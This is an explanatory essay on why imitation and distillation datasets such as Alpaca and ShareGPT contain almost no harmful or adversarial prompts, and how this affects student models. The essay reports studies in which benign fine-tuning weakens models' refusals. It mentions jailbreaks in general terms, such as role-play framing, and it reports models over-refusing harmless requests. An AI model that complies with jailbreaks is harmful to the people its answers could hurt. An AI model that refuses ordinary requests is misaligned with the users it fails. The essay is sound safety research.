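# Missing harmful and adversarial prompts in the data used to imitate language models

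## What imitation data is and why the choice of prompts matters

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it because a strong model's answers are a cheap substitute for human-written examples. Often the student's developer has no access to the teacher's weights or training data, and can only send prompts to a commercial service and save its text replies. The prompts paired with these replies are imitation data. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) calls the practice model imitation.

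In imitation data, a teacher model writes the answers, and the prompts usually come from conversations that users chose to share or from a model instructed to invent them. Few of these prompts are requests that a careful model would refuse. The student model is therefore trained on many examples of the teacher explaining and summarising, but very few of it refusing. How much this gap weakens the student's safety has to be tested empirically, and depends on what the student had learned beforehand.

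### How a chat model is made

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of documents. The resulting base model can continue a passage but follows instructions unreliably. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, and safety training adds harmful requests paired with refusals or careful partial answers. Many developers combine the two in one stage of supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example answers. They often follow it with preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

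Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data and the intermediate models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code. The later stages use much less data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference tuning, with safety as one category in the mix.

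Those later stages still change the model's safety a great deal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench. Supervised fine-tuning for the instruction-following version lowered this to 3.0%. Preference tuning then raised it, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison does not show how much of it was due to the safety examples.

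Developers usually use imitation data during supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a freely available model (the student) and trains it on answers collected from another model (the teacher) instead of human-written ones. If no further training stage follows, any safety training the student gets from its new developer has to come from the prompt mix used in this step, meaning the full set of prompts and the share of each kind.

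### Copying text and matching probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A developer who can read a teacher model's probabilities can train a student model to reproduce all of them, which carries more information than the single token the teacher picked. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) says this requires the teacher's full next-token distribution and a tokenizer (the rule for cutting text into tokens) that both models share. The strongest closed models usually don't provide either one.

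*SODA* (2026) defines the dataset for imitating a model from its text alone as a list of prompts, each with an answer sampled from the teacher. It describes the standard method as plain supervised fine-tuning on those answers.

Training on the teacher's probabilities gives the student more information about each prompt but doesn't widen the range of prompts. A student trained to match its teacher token by token only on cooking questions gets no direct training on how the teacher responds to a bomb threat. Ownership may be the more important difference, since a developer that distills its own larger model also has the prompts used to train that model, including the safety prompts.

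### Harmful, adversarial and dual-use prompts

A harmful prompt is a request that a safety-trained teacher is meant to refuse or answer only in part. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example "How do I blow up a house?" An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is a harmful request worded so that the model fails to refuse it. For example, a user might ask for the same instructions as dialogue for a play about a demolition engineer.

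Dual-use prompts have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the right answer depends on detail and context. For example, "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" is an ordinary safety question. A good answer lists the combinations to avoid but leaves out amounts and advice on confined rooms, which would help a poisoner. Because the teacher model partially answers such prompts instead of refusing, the student model has to be trained on those partial answers to learn which details to leave out.

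Models can also make the opposite error, over-refusal, in which they refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim show a model that, after safety tuning, also declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so a low rate of unsafe answers means little without a check on over-refusal.

### The training objective, split by kind of prompt

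The standard objective for distillation is an average over prompts:

L(S) = E over x in D of KL( T(·|x) || S(·|x) )

Here D is the dataset, x is one prompt from it, T(·|x) is the teacher's probability distribution over answers to x, and S(·|x) is the student's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the student gives low probability to answers the teacher often gives. Training lowers the average L.

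*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applies the same formula to imitation data, where a student is fine-tuned on a teacher's sampled answers. Fine-tuning lowers the average of −log S(y|x) over the teacher's answers y. That average equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's answers, which does not depend on the student. With enough samples, fine-tuning on the text therefore has the same target as matching the teacher's probabilities.

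Now let e be the coverage of harmful, adversarial and dual-use prompts taken together, that is, their share of the dataset. The average splits into two parts:

L(S) = (1 − e) × L_harmless(S) + e × L_harmful(S)

When distillation uses only benign prompts, e is zero and the harmful part of the loss disappears. Two students that behave alike on harmless prompts then have the same loss, even if one refuses every harmful request and the other obeys every one.

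A very small e changes this only slightly. If e = 0.0001, a dataset of 50,000 prompts contains five such prompts. A student that matches the teacher perfectly on harmless prompts but obeys every harmful request the teacher refuses would still differ from the teacher on only one training prompt in 10,000. A developer who compared the two on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the dataset would have about a 90% chance of seeing no disagreement.

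The KL divergence depends on how much probability the student gives to the teacher's answers. It would be infinite if the student gave refusal zero probability where the teacher always refuses, but real models do not assign exact zeros. If we count only two kinds of answer, refusal and compliance, and the student refuses one time in a hundred where the teacher always refuses, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. After weighting by e, this adds 0.00046 to the loss. A student that refuses one time in a million adds about 0.0014. An equally small reduction in loss on the harmless prompts would cancel either amount.

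So the training objective barely constrains behaviour on harmful prompts, but this does not by itself mean the student will be unsafe. A large model can memorise five examples, and it can refuse requests that no example covered. Its behaviour on harmful prompts depends on its starting weights and on how training on other prompts generalises.

A result from outside safety suggests that imitation training can generalize poorly to tasks its data doesn't cover. Gudibande and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations, and its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17 to 10. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test raised the score to 22. Refusing is much simpler than knowing facts, though, so it may generalize better.

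### Raw students and aligned students

A raw student had no safety training before distillation. If it is unsafe afterward, the likely reason is that it learned from the teacher to follow instructions but never saw the teacher refuse one. Following instructions better may even make it more dangerous than the base model, whose answers to harmful requests are often too muddled to use.

A student model aligned to refuse harmful requests can lose those refusals in further training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used harmless instructions to distill a teacher into small, already aligned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and the students' refusals weakened on most of their tests. The absence of a teacher's refusals cannot fully explain this, because ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's reference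 answers, with no teacher, weakened the Gemma and Qwen students' refusals about as much on SORRY-Bench.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, offer an explanation for such losses. Aligned models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions opened with the same few words. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to give one fixed refusal, it learned the phrase almost perfectly within about 100 steps, roughly as fast as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. They argue that a response so loosely tied to the content of the request is easy to learn and to overwrite. Refusals that addressed each request survived further fine-tuning better, but in one run with Mistral 7B, the share of harmful answers still rose from about 11% to 70%.

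Studies that mix raw and aligned students are hard to interpret for this reason. Suppose a student gives unsafe answers to 30% of harmful prompts after benign-only distillation. Distillation made it safer if it was a raw model that started at 40%, but removed most of its protection if it was an aligned model that started at 5%. The remedies may also differ, so an average over both kinds of student gives little guidance on how to help either. A raw student needs to learn to refuse, while an aligned student might only need gentler training or a repeat of some of its earlier safety examples.

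*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) suggests that a student model may magnify small flaws in its teacher's answers. If so, adding more harmful prompts to the imitation data would not necessarily make the student safer.

### Whether refusals carry over without examples

Missing prompts may instead matter little because refusals generalise from few examples or none. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. Three base models given 100 harmful requests refused 48% on average, against 90% for the matching chat models. One of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on data that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half. However, the sample is small, the method counted stock refusal phrases, and small edits to a prompt can change a base model's behaviour considerably.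 Developers may also have filtered the pretraining data of the two newer models or added synthetic text to it.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few tokens of the Olmo 3 base model's answers and let the model write the rest. The share of harmful answers to unsafe requests ranged from almost none to more than 40%, depending on the opening. Both safe and harmful habits were present before any instruction tuning, and harmless imitation data could strengthen either one by changing how the student tends to begin its answers.

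Imitation can also make a model more cautious. Gudibande and colleagues report that their student models produced less toxic text as the amount of ChatGPT data grew, and they attribute this to the models learning to abstain as ChatGPT does. However, their test measured toxic continuations of text, not compliance with harmful requests.

A teacher's trait can also reach the student through data that seem unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues removed every explicit reference to a particular animal from the training data, and the student still acquired the teacher's preference for that animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that the effect does not require the two models to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. A tendency to refuse could conceivably pass the same way, but experiments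 on animal preferences are weak evidence for that.

A few hundred direct examples can also be enough to make a model refuse most harmful requests. Kim and Kim fine-tuned raw base models on 1,280 examples, of which 256 were safety examples. When those were answered with ordinary refusals, their Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of bluntly harmful instructions, but with 25% in the harder HarmBench. It also answered only 39% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in one over-refusal test. Safety prompts made up a fifth of the dataset, far above e = 0.0001. But a dataset of 2.56 million prompts at e = 0.0001 would also contain 256 of them, and it is unclear whether the number or the share matters more.

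The cases test whether a student refuses what its teacher refuses when its training data contains almost no harmful prompts. If refusals generalise easily, raw students with near-zero coverage of such prompts should be almost as safe as their teachers, and adding more should help little. If refusals do not generalise easily, these students should be much less safe than their teachers, and training them on a teacher's answers to harmful prompts should close much of the gap.

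### How researchers measure unsafe responses

The unsafe-response rate is the share of a model's answers to harmful prompts that are judged unsafe. To measure it, researchers take a fixed set of harmful prompts, sample one or more answers to each, and have a judge label every answer safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases or another language model. Papers also call this rate the attack success rate, violation rate or jailbreak success rate. Latif and colleagues define it relative to a specified model, prompt set and evaluation protocol. They score visible reasoning separately from the final answer, because a model can include harmful content in its reasoning before it refuses, and they don't count a missing answer as a refusal.

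Rates of unsafe answers on different benchmarks are not interchangeable. One of Budathoki and colleagues' distilled Llama students gave unsafe answers to 5% of prompts on AdvBench, 9% on JailbreakBench, 31% on SORRY-Bench and 40% on HarmBench. The prompts differed between benchmarks, and so did some of the judges. Prompt sets also vary in quality. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that one supposedly harmful set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

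The number of attempts also affects the reported success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of success on one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A paper that counts the best of many attempts will therefore report far higher rates than one that samples a single answer.

Then there is the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated requests had a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model evaluated the answers. Even a single judge can mislead. If a is the true unsafe rate, the expected measured rate is

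(share of unsafe answers the judge catches) × a + (share of safe answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true rate of unsafe answers of 0.50, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's measured rate is 0.60 for one model and 0.46 for the other. It follows that the judge catches 90% of the first model's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second.

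The most reliable comparison is therefore between the same student before and after distillation, with the same prompts, judge and settings. This comparison can still mislead, because distillation also changes the length and style of the student's answers, and the judge may make different mistakes on the new style.

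## Alpaca: prompts written by a model

Alpaca is a chat model that a Stanford group released in March 2023 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). The group fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with no safety training, on about 52,000 tasks that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had both invented and answered. They did not add safety training afterward.

Alpaca is therefore a raw student trained purely on imitation data. The group also published its code, so we can trace where harmful requests went missing. The dataset has stayed in use longer than the model, and in 2026 researchers still used it as a standard harmless dataset to study how fine-tuning affects aligned models.

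### How the data were generated

The recipe came from Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, who wanted instruction data without paying people to write it. They and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. The rest of the procedure ran in a loop:

1. GPT-3, at that point a plain base model, saw eight tasks (six seeds and two it had written earlier) and continued the list with new ones.
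2. A second query sorted the new tasks into classification tasks and everything else.
3. A third query produced an input and an answer for each task. For classification tasks GPT-3 chose the label first and then wrote an input to fit, because it otherwise favoured one label.
4. Filters removed repeats and malformed items, and the surviving tasks joined the pool from which the next round drew its examples.

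The loop produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and judged that 92% were valid tasks, but that only 58% of the answers were correct.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on its own output, so teacher and student were the same model. The Stanford group turned the method into distillation by using a stronger, instruction-tuned teacher and a different student. It also shortened the procedure. Its generation script gives the teacher three randomly chosen seeds and has it continue the list, with an instruction, an optional input and an answer for each item. To save money, the group requested 20 instructions per call.

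The data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight A100 chips, which Taori and colleagues price at under $100. The datasheet, tatsu-lab's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, reports 52,002 examples, about 40% of which include an input, such as an article to summarise.

The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test prompts covered topics such as emails, social media and productivity tools, so the near tie is not evidence of how either model responds to harmful requests.

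### Where harmful requests drop out

The seeds set the pattern for the generated prompts, and the Self-Instruct method doesn't require any seed that a model should refuse. Even if one of the 175 seeds had been a harmful request answered with a refusal, it would have appeared in only 3 of every 175 calls to the teacher, or 1.7%.

Stanford's shortcut made the human-written seeds matter more. In the original loop, a harmful task that GPT-3 happened to write could later serve as an example and lead to similar tasks. The Stanford script draws its examples only from the seeds, so a harmful task written by the model could not lead to others in this way.

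The teacher model's training may also have contributed. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 to follow instructions, which might have made it less likely to generate harmful tasks. A simpler explanation is that a model continuing a list of ordinary tasks writes more ordinary tasks. Counting the harmful requests in the original Self-Instruct data, which came from a GPT-3 model without such tuning, would be one way to separate the two explanations.

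Other researchers soon set out to fix the gap. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) adds a step to Self-Instruct in which the model receives a type of instruction and a topic and writes new instructions to match. The step's stated aim was to widen the range of adversarial instructions.

The script's filters do not screen for harm. They drop instructions of three words or fewer, those above 150 words, and those that begin with "Write a program". They also drop instructions containing words such as "image", "file" or "music", which refer to things a text model cannot handle. The 150-word limit would, however, exclude the long role-play scripts that many jailbreaks use.

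The filter for repeats would also remove one of two instructions that are worded almost identically, even if one is harmless and the other harmful. It computes ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two instructions share in the same order, and discards a new instruction that scores above 0.7 against any earlier one. Kim and Kim's work on over-refusal includes the pair "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a house?" Each question has seven words, and six of them match in order, so the score is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the filter would discard whichever came second. Pairs like this show a student model most clearly where the line between harmless and harmful lies.

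So harmful requests were mostly absent before any filter ran. The filters then made a few kinds of useful safety examples less likely to stay in the data.

### About five prompts in 52,002

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WILDCHAT*, ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful text, over several chat datasets. The tool flagged 0.01% of Alpaca's prompts and 0.02% of its answers.

For the prompts, Zhao and colleagues report a share of 0.01%, or about 5 of 52,002. They round to two decimal places, so the true share is between 0.005% and 0.015%, or 3 to 7 prompts. Coverage is then about 0.0001, the value used earlier to illustrate how little such prompts add to the training loss.

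*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which the moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 plainly harmful instructions. If the tool missed the same share in Alpaca and raised no false alarms, the real number of harmful prompts would be between 18 and 41, still fewer than one in a thousand. The count is also a poor measure of dual-use prompts, because many of them contain nothing that a classifier would flag.

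By the same arithmetic, the tool flagged 8 to 13 answers (0.02%), more than the largest possible number of flagged prompts. Each Alpaca example has one prompt and one answer, so the tool must have flagged at least one answer without flagging its prompt.

This is less surprising because Stanford had text-davinci-003 write each prompt and its answer together while continuing a list. Every task already in the list had a completed answer, which made another completed answer more likely. Even the answers to the few harmful prompts in Alpaca may therefore not show how text-davinci-003 would have treated a real user who asked the same thing.

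### What Stanford said about safety

Taori and colleagues at Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research for three reasons. LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, and OpenAI's terms barred using its outputs to build competing models. The third reason was that they had "not designed adequate safety measures", so Alpaca was not ready for general use. They listed toxicity, stereotypes and false statements among its faults and showed it producing fluent misinformation, but they did not report an unsafe-response rate.

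Alpaca's public demo had a content filter and watermarked its output. Taori and colleagues later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and added that it had mostly served its purpose. The filter used OpenAI's moderation tool, the same one that missed 83 of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful instructions. Since Alpaca had almost no training in refusing, the filter was the main protection against answering harmful requests.

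### Alpaca data and aligned students

Later in 2023, Qi and colleagues tested how such data would affect models that already refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca for one pass through the data, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for the first and Meta's recommended settings for the second.

The test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the reported rate is the share of answers that scored 5, which is a strict definition of unsafe. The system prompt stayed the same before and after fine-tuning.

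| Student | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Dolly, the second dataset, did nearly as much damage even though people wrote its prompts, so the problem does not depend on model-written prompts. In every run, the damage was greater for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, but extra passes through the data did not always do so.

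Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but tested neither. New training might overwrite the model's safety training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Alternatively, helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, so that training a model to be helpful makes it less likely to refuse.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

The effect persists in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned seven aligned chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,600 Alpaca examples, three times each. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs, with a median rise of 22. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, depending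 only on the random seed.

Their main experiment tests the forgetting explanation. For each aligned model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction, the probe should have failed.

The probe still worked almost perfectly on activations at the end of the user's request, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the answer. There, in the models whose refusals had weakened, harmful requests looked much more like harmless ones, and the probe's original threshold missed a median of 39% of them. The shift was largest for the requests that a model went on to answer.

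This is good evidence against the simplest version of forgetting, in which the model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The models still carried that information but no longer used it to refuse. However, the probe performed worse on requests from sources that were not in its training data, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the shift before the answer causes the compliance.

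Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view with a different method in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its unsafe-response rate on HEx-PHI, a benchmark that came out of Qi and colleagues' work, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. In a version of the Llama model with extra safety training, the internal signal for refusing was still present after fine-tuning but was now weaker than the signal for complying.

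The damage was also easy to undo. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut that safety-trained Llama's unsafe rate from 59.6% to 2.1% with no further training, and ten safety examples brought it to zero.

The two papers differ on where in the network the change happens. Guo and colleagues place it in the final layer, partly because copying that layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the preference for refusing. But the final layer's activations almost directly determine the next word, so copying them would have a large effect wherever the change began. Cao and colleagues saw the difference by halfway through the network in five of eight models, which fits a change that starts earlier.

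The harshness of Guo and colleagues' training may also have contributed to the rise in unsafe answers. The same run cut Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. When they used LoRA on the same number of examples, the unsafe rate ended at 2.4%, lower than where it began, though it reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible explanations, including that alignment mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

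The most useful result on missing prompts comes from a control in which Cao and colleagues trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Neither dataset teaches refusal, yet Llama-3.1-8B complied with no more than 1.4% of harmful requests after training on either one. Only OLMo-2-13B lost much of its refusal behaviour, and only after training on the mathematics data.

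A lack of harmful prompts is therefore not enough to make an aligned student unsafe. Alpaca seems to make the student less safe because it contains thousands of varied instructions with answers that simply carry them out. Adding harmful prompts with refusals might still protect the student by providing counterexamples, but that needs a separate test.

### Refusals that LLaMA already had

Alpaca started from LLaMA 7B, a base model, and not from an aligned model that then lost its refusals. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, LLaMA 7B refused about half of the harmful requests.

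LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, a chat model built on it, gave long, moralising explanations. The researchers also looked for a "refusal direction", a pattern of activation that separates harmful from harmless requests, and tried removing it. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in the other two base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, which suggests that chat training had strengthened a mechanism they already had. It also worked on Vicuna but not on the LLaMA base model, so Vicuna's training may have added a new way of refusing. The researchers warn that the difference could also be due to LLaMA being a weak model in general, since it sometimes just repeated the instruction.

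The wording around a request can strongly affect whether models like these refuse it. Vicuna normally runs with a system prompt, a short introduction that describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". The researchers left it out when they tested LLaMA, because they did not want the base model to pick up the role from the prompt. In a follow-up test in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests without the system prompt and 100% with it, although many of those refusals were claims that it did not understand or could not help.

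The introduction contains nothing about refusing. One commenter guessed that assistants in ordinary text often turn down harmful requests, so a model that predicts an assistant's next words predicts a refusal. If that is right, some of an imitation model's caution may come from the chat format rather than from the teacher's answers.

Any safety figure for Alpaca should therefore be compared with LLaMA's. If Alpaca refused half of a set of harmful requests, LLaMA might already have refused as many before it was trained on the imitation data. If Alpaca refused only a tenth, the training might have made refusals less frequent, not just failed to add them.

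Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained chat models from the Llama 2 7B base model on ordinary chat data plus different numbers of safety examples, then fine-tuned each one on Alpaca.

| Safety examples before Alpaca | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% |
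| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% |
| About 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% |

Hsiung and colleagues argue that safety training wears off faster when its examples resemble the later fine-tuning data. Their evidence on Alpaca is mixed. With 5,000 safety examples, 44.7% of answers were unsafe for the most similar set and 39.7% for the least similar set, but with 1,000 examples, a random set led to more unsafe answers than either.

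The first row of the table matters more here. Alpaca made the student without safety training slightly safer, by 8 points, though some of that may be because the quality of its ordinary answers also fell. The same data erased everything that 1,000 safety examples had achieved. The student without safety training was therefore about as unsafe after training on Alpaca as before, and its high rate came from the lack of safety training.

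## ShareGPT and later collections of shared conversations

A model generated Alpaca's prompts by continuing a list of ordinary tasks. Real users are less predictable, and some ask for harmful things, so their conversations could supply some of the missing harmful prompts. By March 2023 developers had a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to publish through ShareGPT. The number of harmful prompts in it depended on what users wanted to share and what curators later removed.

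### How ShareGPT became training data

ShareGPT was a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link. Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston launched it in December 2022, and people used it more than 4,500 times within days, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*. Others then downloaded the conversations in bulk through the site's API. The dataset card for *ShareGPT90K* describes about 90,000 conversations scraped before the API closed.

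The best-known model trained on this data is Vicuna, which LMSYS, a team from Berkeley and several other universities, released in March 2023. *Vicuna* (2023) describes fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. The team first removed "some inappropriate or low-quality samples", but did not report how many it removed or what it counted as inappropriate. It warned that it had not optimised Vicuna enough to guarantee safety. Like Stanford with Alpaca, it screened the public demo with OpenAI's moderation tool.

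Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley built a broader collection called ShareGPT-Mix. They started with about 90,000 ShareGPT dialogues and kept about 50,000 after removing repeated queries and non-English conversations. They then added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a corpus that pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on two Discord servers.

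The queries varied in wording. On average, a query's closest match elsewhere in the dataset scored only 8% on BLEU, a measure of shared wording, compared with 61% in an academic instruction dataset. But varied wording does not guarantee that a dataset includes harmful requests. Gudibande and colleagues sorted 50 random ShareGPT queries by hand into categories such as coding, brainstorming and summarization, and none of the categories was for harmful requests. However, a sample of 50 would probably miss such requests if they made up less than 1% of the data.

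### Why people share some conversations

Tey and Eccleston advertised ShareGPT as a way to share your "wildest ChatGPT conversations", a phrase also used in its Chrome Web Store listing. *sharetrawl* is a collection of shared conversations last updated in September 2026. Its maintainers similarly say that people publish whatever is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

Someone who asks for help with a crime and is refused has little reason to post the conversation, and someone who means to commit the crime has good reason not to. People might share a refusal if it is absurd, such as when the model declines a harmless request, and they might also share a jailbreak that worked. If so, the few harmful prompts in such data will come with more successful jailbreaks and fewer routine refusals than is typical. Nobody has compared shared conversations with the same users' unshared ones,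 so this remains a guess about motives.

### Flagged prompts in five datasets

Zhao and colleagues ran the same moderation check on Alpaca and on the five datasets below, including WildChat, their own collection of ChatGPT conversations. They counted by turn (one user message and the reply to it). The last column is their rate multiplied by the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | Where the prompts came from | Turns | User turns flagged | Approximate number |
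|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Experts wrote them | 15,011 | 0.00% | 0 |
| ShareGPT | Users chose to share them | 330,000 | 0.16% | 530 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers wrote them for the dataset | 108,000 | 0.53% | 570 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A website logged them | 2.0 million | 3.08% | 62,000 |
| WildChat | A website logged them | 2.6 million | 6.05% | 160,000 |

The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a sample of 1,000 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 4%.

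ShareGPT's rate is 16 times Alpaca's 0.01% but still very low. A student that obeyed all 530 flagged prompts and otherwise matched its teacher would differ from it on about one turn in 620. The flagged prompts may affect training even less than this suggests. LMSYS computed Vicuna's loss only on ChatGPT's words, and ShareGPT answers average about 350 tokens. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, a 50-token refusal has a seventh of the weight of a typical answer.

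### What the moderation tool misses

These rates depend heavily on the tool, which has five categories in Zhao and colleagues' breakdown: harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A polite request for malware, a forged invoice or a nerve agent fits none of them well. The tool can therefore count crude messages fairly accurately but miss many of the prompts that matter most for safety.

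Lin, Wang and colleagues (*TOXICCHAT*, 2023) measured how much OpenAI's tool misses on real chatbot traffic. They collected 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to the Vicuna demo and labelled them, using a classifier to set aside those that were almost certainly harmless. They judged 7.10% to be toxic and 1.75% to be jailbreak attempts. The tool caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and 10.5% of the jailbreaks, close to the 17 in 100 that it caught among Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions. When it flagged a message, it was right 84.3% of the time.

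We can use these two figures to correct ShareGPT's rate. The true share of toxic messages is the flagged share, times the fraction of flags that are right, divided by the fraction of toxic messages caught:

0.16% × 0.843 / 0.117 ≈ 1.2%

That would be about 3,800 turns in ShareGPT instead of 530. The correction is rough. Applying it in reverse gives an expected flag rate of about 1% for messages to the Vicuna demo, but Zhao and colleagues found 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes largely from the same website. The tool's miss rate evidently varies with the kind of message and the version of the tool.

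Using a second classifier also changes the result. Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, on WildChat as well. It flagged 8.12% of user turns, and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%. Both tools flagged only 3.73% of turns, while at least one flagged 10.46%. The researchers read a selection of the turns that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic.

### Volunteered conversations and full logs

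ShareGPT's users decided after each conversation whether to publish it, whereas the websites behind LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat recorded conversations as they happened. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 models on the Vicuna demo and on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. Visitors agreed to the recording in the terms of use. WildChat gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who consented, in two separate steps, to the publication of their chats.

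Full logs include prompts that people would not have chosen to publish, which probably accounts for much of the gap in the table. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHARECHAT* that people who know researchers are watching may behave better than they would in private, which would bias the logs in the other direction. WildChat, where this effect should lower the rate, has the highest rate of all, so other influences must have been stronger. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a free service with no account attracts people who want to say things they would avoid saying elsewhere. Links to the service also circulated on Reddit, so certain communities there may be overrepresented.

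Neither ShareGPT nor WildChat is therefore a fair sample of what people ask chatbots. A developer with logs from an ordinary commercial service might find a rate of harmful prompts anywhere between the two.

Most of the additional flagged material in the logs is sexual. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of WildChat's flagged user turns. The other flagged turns make up about 0.7% of the dataset, or about 18,000 messages. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found sexual content in 33,968 of the 54,427 flagged conversations, or 62%. Training on these logs would give a student model many examples of ChatGPT's responses to erotic role-play, but far fewer of its responses to questions about weapons or fraud.

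### Newer collections of shared conversations

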